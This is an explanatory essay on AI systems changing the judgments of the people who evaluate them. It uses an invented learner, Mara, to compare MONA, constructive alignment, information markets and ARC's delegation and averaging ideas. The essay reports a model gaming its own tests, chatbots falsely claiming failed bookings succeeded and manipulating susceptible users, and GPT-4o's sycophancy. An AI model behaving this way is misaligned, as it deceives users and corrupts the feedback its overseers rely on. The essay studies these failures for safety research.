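
In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed moving the judgment in the opposite direction. They wanted to stop AI systems from learning multi-step plans that no human would understand until too late.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. In MONA it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval at the time:

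$$\text{ordinary credit for } a_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \text{MONA credit for } a_t = r_t + f_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $f_t$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be. The overseer may look as far ahead as she likes, but what actually happens later doesn't affect the training of earlier steps.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It didn't learn this with MONA, which gave the tests no credit for the program's later success.

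The same approach would help with an explainer that prepares Mara for S over two lessons. Suppose it first teaches her that only experts need to worry about the small print. That lesson earns 4 and S then earns 9, for a total of 13, while two pleasant summaries would earn $6 + 6 = 12$. Ordinary training will therefore favour the preparation. If the overseer foresees no good reason for the first lesson, its reward under MONA is only 4, compared with 6 for a pleasant summary, so the explainer learns to give the summary instead.

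S on its own is harder to stop, because it changes its judge in a single step. If the overseer hears all of S before approving it and finds it as convincing as Mara does, the overseer's approval also comes from a later self that S has already changed. MONA was designed for plans that unfold over several steps, so this isn't really a failure of the method. But final reward can make influencing Bob worthwhile even when the plan is cut down to one step.

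The overseer could instead approve lessons from a short description, as the earlier Mara does, but then the explainer will give P. A statistician who already understands dropouts would be a better overseer. She could read S without adopting it and would approve T. MONA then works, but it applies the statistician's standard instead of Mara's, and somebody has to choose the statistician.

The developer also has to be careful about where the overseer's foresight comes from. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommender systems that pick one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. Each choice looks short-sighted, but if the company keeps retraining the system on what users did, then under favourable assumptions it will end up choosing as if it had planned the whole session. An overseer who learned which lessons to approve by studying which pupils ended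 up grateful could bring the pupils' later approval back into MONA in the same way.

Looking less far ahead isn't always safer, either. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the site less later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But looking further ahead discourages bad influence only if people eventually rate it poorly, and Mara after S never does.

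### What happened when systems learned from users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues tested what chatbots would learn from their users' approval. They used simulated users and small models that are now well out of date. When booking trips, the chatbots learned to claim success after a booking had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, they learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

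When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This would be hard to notice in practice. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing none with those users.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to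 like it.

Several changes went into that update, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's standards, since people can enjoy flattery without learning anything from it. But users' approval did favor releasing the model, and the developer soon regretted relying on that approval.

### How much judgments drift anyway

People also change their answers when nobody is explaining anything to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children they had, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Participants compared 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder to remember.

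The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks changed their answers to the same pair of patients about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They changed their answers least often when nearly everything favoured one patient, and more often when the decision involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

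An explainer who wants to know whether a lesson changed Mara's judgment needs figures like these for comparison. If 15% of her answers to difficult questions would have changed anyway, finding that 15% changed after a lesson is no evidence that the lesson did anything. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a difference from how the person's evaluations would have developed if the AI had done nothing, so applying their definition requires measuring that development first.

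Drift also weakens the case for relying on the earlier self, because the developer has to record her preferences on a particular day. AI models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable participants, and those error rates grew over time. A rule that requires every self to agree is even more sensitive to drift. Mara after T rates P at exactly 4, so P would fail if she were in a slightly worse mood that day.

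Some of the drift seemed to come from participants simplifying their decisions over the sessions and relying on fewer facts about the patients, while other participants just seemed inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but that choices alone often don't show which is which. Someone who stops considering how much a patient drank may have decided it's unfair to hold the drinking against him, or may have got bored by the fortieth pair.

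### Limiting how far an AI can move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose restricting how the systems do it. In their "constructive alignment", the system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that meet five conditions. The system shouldn't set her immediate wants against her deeper values. She should endorse the result at the end. The system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, and it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

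Most of these sound sensible, but the one about endorsement uses the person's final state of mind, so on its own it would let S pass with a 9. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences under the AI with the preferences the person would have had under a baseline policy, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step.

For Mara, one can try this by treating her four ratings as her preferences and adding up how far each one moves. The earlier Mara's ratings of T, S, P and no explanation are 5, 5, 6 and 4. After T they are 8, 2, 4 and 4, and after S they are 3, 9, 5 and 4. If the baseline is to say nothing, the distances are

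$$T: |8-5| + |2-5| + |4-6| + |4-4| = 8$$

$$S: |3-5| + |9-5| + |5-6| + |4-4| = 7$$

So a cap of 7 would allow S and forbid T. Straight-line distance, which Kanwal and Tran also suggest, puts them in the same order, at 4.7 and 4.6. The case is invented, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a good lesson can easily change someone more than a bad one.

Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for education it might be a human tutor. If a good tutor would have taught Mara T, then T is at distance 0 from the baseline, and S is at distance

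$$|3-8| + |9-2| + |5-4| + |4-4| = 13$$

The same cap now allows T and forbids S. This is a much better result, but it comes entirely from the choice of tutor. If the seller supplies the tutor, S will be at distance 0 and T at 13.

The condition on factual beliefs is more promising for Mara because it doesn't depend on what she thinks of the lesson. If the drug is useless and S makes her more confident that it works, S violates the condition even if she is grateful for it. To apply the condition, someone other than Mara would need good evidence about the drug, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where such evidence is scarce. They also limit the condition to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it can't be used to judge whether the doctor should have persuaded her to care more about side effects.

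## Consulting other versions of the learner

The earlier Mara knows too little about T and S to rank them, and each later Mara judges by the lesson she has heard. Several proposals therefore rely on the judgment of some other version of her. This could be a Mara who knows everything relevant, a copy that reads a lesson and then forgets it, or a large group of the Maras she might have become.

### The fully informed self

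Philosophers became interested in fully informed selves because people often want things that would be bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully and vividly informed version of her, who made no errors of reasoning, would want her present self to want. Norlin (1995) calls this figure the "Ideal Advisor". Her role as an advisor matters because a fully informed Mara, who already knows about dropouts, has no use for a lesson on them but would presumably want the ordinary Mara to hear it.

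Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares whole lives has to know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the paper, describes two ways she might find out. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then she would know too much when she came to the later ones. Someone who has already been a surgeon and a sailor can't find out what it is like to spend a lifetime in one village without ever thinking of leaving. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and come to each one fresh, but then she might give a different verdict each time, and the verdicts would have to be combined somehow.

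Sobel also suggests that the adviser might go mad from the difficulty of her choices, or despise her ordinary self so much that she wants that self dead. Gwern dismisses these as human problems that an idealised mind needn't have. It is harder to dismiss Sobel's more general point, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limits the theory removes are part of what makes us value things as we do. For example, a person who had lived a thousand lives might not care much about keeping one friend.

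Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why the adviser should have any authority. According to Norlin, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and an adviser who has learned everything might care about other things. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so the theory can take account of the kind of person she wants to be.

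Mara's adviser needs to hear only two lessons, so she probably won't go mad, but she has to hear one of them first. Suppose she hears T first. When the seller then tells her to look at the size of the effect, she asks what happened to the patients who left. She probably ends up comparing effect sizes only among trials that pass T's checks. Suppose instead that she hears S first. She already rates T at 3, so she may think the statistician is fussing over a few missing patients when the effect is enormous. After hearing the same two lessons, one Mara would recommend T and the other S.

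Railton could answer that neither of them is fully informed yet. A fully informed Mara would know whether the drug works and what happened to the patients who left. If she wanted a drug that works, knew all this and still recommended S, she would be reasoning badly. This is a good answer for T and S, but not for the case where the doctor talks to Mara about side effects. Suppose the doctor describes one patient who was too tired to read to his grandchildren and another who lived long enough to meet his first grandchild. Mara may be moved more by whichever story she hears first, and no further fact would show that she had heard them in the wrong order.

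Some of Sobel's critics say he asks for too much precision. Gwern thinks the argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is only roughly right, as people do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could assess a life from the facts about it without living it. These replies are fairly convincing about whether one mind could hold enough information, but they don't address the order in which the lessons are heard. The two Maras who heard both lessons give opposite advice, which is a worse problem than slight imprecision.

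A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that if well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, neither life may be better for her. That seems sensible when the choice is between comfort and extra years. But if informed versions of Mara can disagree, the doctor can't defend her story by saying that a fully informed Mara would have agreed with it.

David Enoch questions why anyone should idealise the judge. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, there is an obvious reason to inform Mara's adviser if the adviser's verdict is meant to track something independent of it, such as whether the drug works. It's less clear why the verdict has to be informed if it is what makes a life good for Mara. So the case for consulting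 the adviser is clearest where a researcher with the same information could check the drug directly instead.

### A copy that reads and forgets

Mara can't consult a fully informed version of herself, but a language model can read a document for her and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market built on this idea. Each buyer was a language model with a question to answer and a budget. Sellers offered passages from 725 research papers about language models, and the buyer could read a whole passage before deciding whether to pay. It kept the passages it bought, and the market erased the rest from the buyer's memory.

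Another language model read each passage and wrote a question that the passage answered. After some filtering, the researchers picked the best 110 questions by hand. They called the passage used to write each question its gold passage. In one test, buyers chose among the gold passage and two other relevant ones for 30 questions, at various prices. When GPT-4 could read the passages instead of only the titles of the papers and sections, it bought only the gold passage about 17% more often. The increase was 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5.

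Inspection also led to better final answers for the same amount of money, as judged by GPT-4. Without it, the answers stopped improving once a buyer had spent about $50 of the market's play money. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4's judgments and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

When the researchers offered GPT-3.5 two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, it often mistakenly bought both. It stopped doing so when they had it write out an argument between two characters, one who wanted the best information and one who hated wasting money. The order of the passages also affected the models' choices. Llama 2 favoured the last of three, GPT-3.5 avoided the first, and GPT-4 had only a slight bias against the last. These models are now very old, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to current ones.

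This is a good answer to Arrow's paradox. The buyer finds out what the information is worth before paying, and the seller doesn't lose it to someone who reads it and doesn't pay. But it doesn't stop a lesson from shaping the standard the buyer judges it by, because the copy must decide while it still remembers the lesson. If S convinces the copy, the copy will judge S as Mara would after hearing it, and will pay for it. The market erases only what the copy rejects, so Mara then gets S as well. A system trained on final reward has the same weakness. The experiment could hardly have revealed this problem, because each buyer's question stayed the same and the researchers had chosen the right passage in advance.

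One fresh copy could hear T and then rate S while another heard S and then rated T, which Mara can't do alone. If the copies react as she would, the developer could fill in the whole table of ratings, including the 2 and the 3, without teaching Mara anything. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the table.

### Letting the copy ask for a second opinion

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, point out that a buyer who has read one piece of information may still lack another that would change its value. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows a claim that would raise her estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. The buyer's payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. By her own later beliefs, the claim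 alone and the claim with its context are worth

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 0.31, \qquad 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.04$$

So a seller paid according to this value will leave out the context, even though the buyer reads everything he offers before she pays.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution is to let the copy use the market again while it decides whether to buy. A rival can then sell it the missing context, and another copy can decide whether that context is worth buying. Everything the copies have bought stays available for the final choice, rather than being used only for the decision one step earlier. Suppose someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice, and first learns that legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy. At the next stage she learns that boiling removes the toxins. If she can use that fact only to decide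 which of the first two facts to buy, she won't have it when she chooses her meal, and the best she can do is eat the rice. They prove that a rational buyer would, in advance, prefer their arrangement to any other in which she has to pay for the information that helps her decide.

They also suggest a version for training AI systems. Copies of an AI take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. A person then scores each contribution in light of all the others. This can still suppress good advice, because no copy will offer advice if an easy objection would defeat it and answering that objection takes a lot of work. This could easily happen to T, since the seller can say in five seconds that every trial loses some patients, while the statistician might need an hour to explain why the loss matters here.

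Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say they want to find out what the buyer would do if she were as smart as the AI. This idea is close to Railton's adviser, except that the buyer gets her information one purchase at a time. In their mathematics, her values stay fixed, so what she buys can change her beliefs but not her standards. If offered T, a copy that had adopted S as its standard would rate it 3 and decline to buy it.

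### Handing the judgment on

The next two proposals come from the appendices of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mainly discuss how to make an AI report plain facts it knows, such as whether a thief has swapped a diamond for a fake while the camera still shows a diamond. They then ask how honest answers to such questions could guide a powerful AI, given that people don't yet know what would make the distant future good.

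Their suggestion is that a person needn't judge the distant future herself, because she can choose who will judge next. She looks at the people she might be tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today, and asks simple questions about them. If the AI locks the door, perhaps tomorrow's self will have eaten, and if it doesn't, perhaps she will have missed a meal. She chooses the self she would rather trust, called $H_1$. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would choose as $H_2$, and so on for a long time:

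$$\text{today's self} \to H_1 \to H_2 \to \dots \to H_n$$

The AI then picks the action it predicts $H_n$ would like best. Each self judges only nearby facts she can understand, and later selves have had time to learn more. She can also choose someone other than herself, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.

This is much like approving a source and a method in advance, except that Mara repeats the approval every day. She can make sure that tomorrow's Mara has slept and that nobody has threatened her. But S would probably pass these checks, because today's Mara sees that tomorrow's Mara had a pleasant talk with a salesman and feels well informed. If she picks that Mara as $H_1$, someone who judges by S will make the next choice.

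Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose each daily handover has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and no later self can repair the damage. The chain would then have a 69% chance of lasting a year and a 16% chance of lasting five. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already live with it whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. They add that the AI would mostly need to keep people safe and preserve their options while they worked out what they wanted, and wouldn't need to predict in detail what distant people will think.

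This is a reasonable reply about ordinary mistakes. It is less reassuring if a clever explainer is choosing which Mara will exist tomorrow.

### Averaging over possible selves

Christiano and colleagues discuss that case too. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can't find anything wrong with how he reached this view. The kind of honest AI they have in mind might not help him, because it reports only facts people can understand, and the advertisement may have worked in a way nobody understands.

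Before he saw the advertisement, he could have seen many others instead, and he had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the people he might have become would think a world full of paperclips was a bad result. So the AI can judge that world by the average opinion of these possible selves. It doesn't need to know how the advertisement worked, or even that anyone manipulated him.

Christiano and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple version for Mara would be

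$$\bar{R}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of explanations the earlier Mara can't tell apart, and $\theta_i$ is her state of mind after the $i$th of them. Suppose there are ten, eight of which would leave her judging as she does after T and two as she does after S. The averages for T and S are

$$T: \frac{8\times 8 + 2\times 3}{10} = 7.0, \qquad S: \frac{8\times 2 + 2\times 9}{10} = 3.4$$

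The earlier Mara can't tell the lessons apart, but the AI can, so it can use these averages to choose T. Mara after T and Mara after S each give the other's lesson a low rating. This is the first rule in which those ratings count in T's favour, whereas Pettigrew's weighted sum leaves them out.

The result changes completely if eight of the ten explanations would leave her judging as after S.

| Hearers who judge as after T | Hearers who judge as after S | T | S | P | No explanation |
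|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

With these ratings, T beats S exactly when more than half of the hearers judge the way the learner would after hearing T. So averaging keeps Mara from an unusual lesson, whether it is bad or good.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example about air. Suppose people can reason well over many years only in something close to the present atmosphere. If someone altered it slightly, they would seem fine at first but slowly go mad. An AI that imagined many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, and might conclude that the mad people were right and the sane ones were the exception. When most lessons resemble S, Mara after T is like the sane people and might likewise be treated as the exception.

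Their remedy is to treat the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn. One such argument is that a particular atmosphere most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would have happened by default, because a manipulator may have arranged the default. This remedy works better for air than for lessons, because people have always breathed roughly the same air, but there is no natural way to learn about drug trials. One could ask that Mara be rested and free to consult critics, but S might convince her even then.

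The seller can also skew the count by publishing eight slightly different versions of S. Most of the lessons Mara might come across will then favour S, though none is any better than before. Christiano and colleagues rely on subtle manipulation being rare, because it happens only when someone chooses his actions very carefully. That may be true of advertisements that turn people into paperclip makers, but lessons that suit a seller are common.

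Knowing who wrote the lessons would help Mara here. Suppose eight of the ten lessons favour S and two favour T, and she learns that the seller wrote seven of the eight. If she sets those seven aside, one lesson for S and two for T remain, and T leads by 6.3 to 4.3.

### Judging a world from outside it

It might also be easier for an AI to get a good evaluation by changing its future judges than by helping them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that is supposed to acquire resources for people to use later. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be much easier to manipulate people into being delighted with whatever they get.

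They therefore want to separate the person who evaluates a possible world from the people who live in it. The evaluator might live in a different possible future, and would ask today's AI what it predicts will happen in the world she is judging. Making the people in that world easy to please doesn't raise the AI's score, because they don't give the score. Final reward has no such separation, which is why the AI gained by changing Bob.

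One can try this with Mara's original table by leaving out the rating each lesson gets from the Mara who heard it. This drops the 9 that Mara after S gave S, but also the 8 that Mara after T gave T. The earlier Mara rates T at 5, Mara after S rates it 3, and Mara after P rates it 5, for an average of 4.3. S averages 4.0, and P, the pleasant summary, has the highest average at 5.0.

Separation also doesn't help if someone has already manipulated the evaluator. If the seller teaches S to the evaluator, she will approve of worlds where people learn S, no matter how carefully the AI keeps her out of them. The averaging test is meant to help with this. The evaluator may also want different things from the people she is judging, which Christiano and colleagues consider a serious complication. A Mara who cares most about extra years might give a low score to the life of a Mara who cares most about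 comfort, even if nobody has manipulated either.

### Predicting selves who will never exist

The delegation chain and the averaging test both require the AI to predict what people would say in situations that mostly never happen. For Mara's average, it has to predict how she would judge after each of ten lessons, though she will hear at most one. A few mistakes may not change the result. If eight lessons really favour T, the AI would have to get four of them wrong to choose S, but if only six do, two mistakes would be enough.

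Christiano and colleagues think such predictions are easiest when the AI is comparing its own possible actions, since it has to predict their consequences anyway. The predictions are much harder when the AI has to work out what an opponent might have done instead. It may know that a marketer is trying to influence Mara but be unable to think of the advertisements he considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that general reasoning about the marketer would be enough, but they call this "plausible but far from certain".

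If the lessons are short, a researcher could check some of these predictions with real people. She could randomly assign each of the ten lessons to a different group of people like Mara, then ask everyone to rate all ten. This would show how many of the lessons favour T for a typical learner, though it would require teaching some people S. She could use copies of a language model instead, but only if the copies react to lessons as people do. An influence that takes five years to have its effects would be much harder to test.
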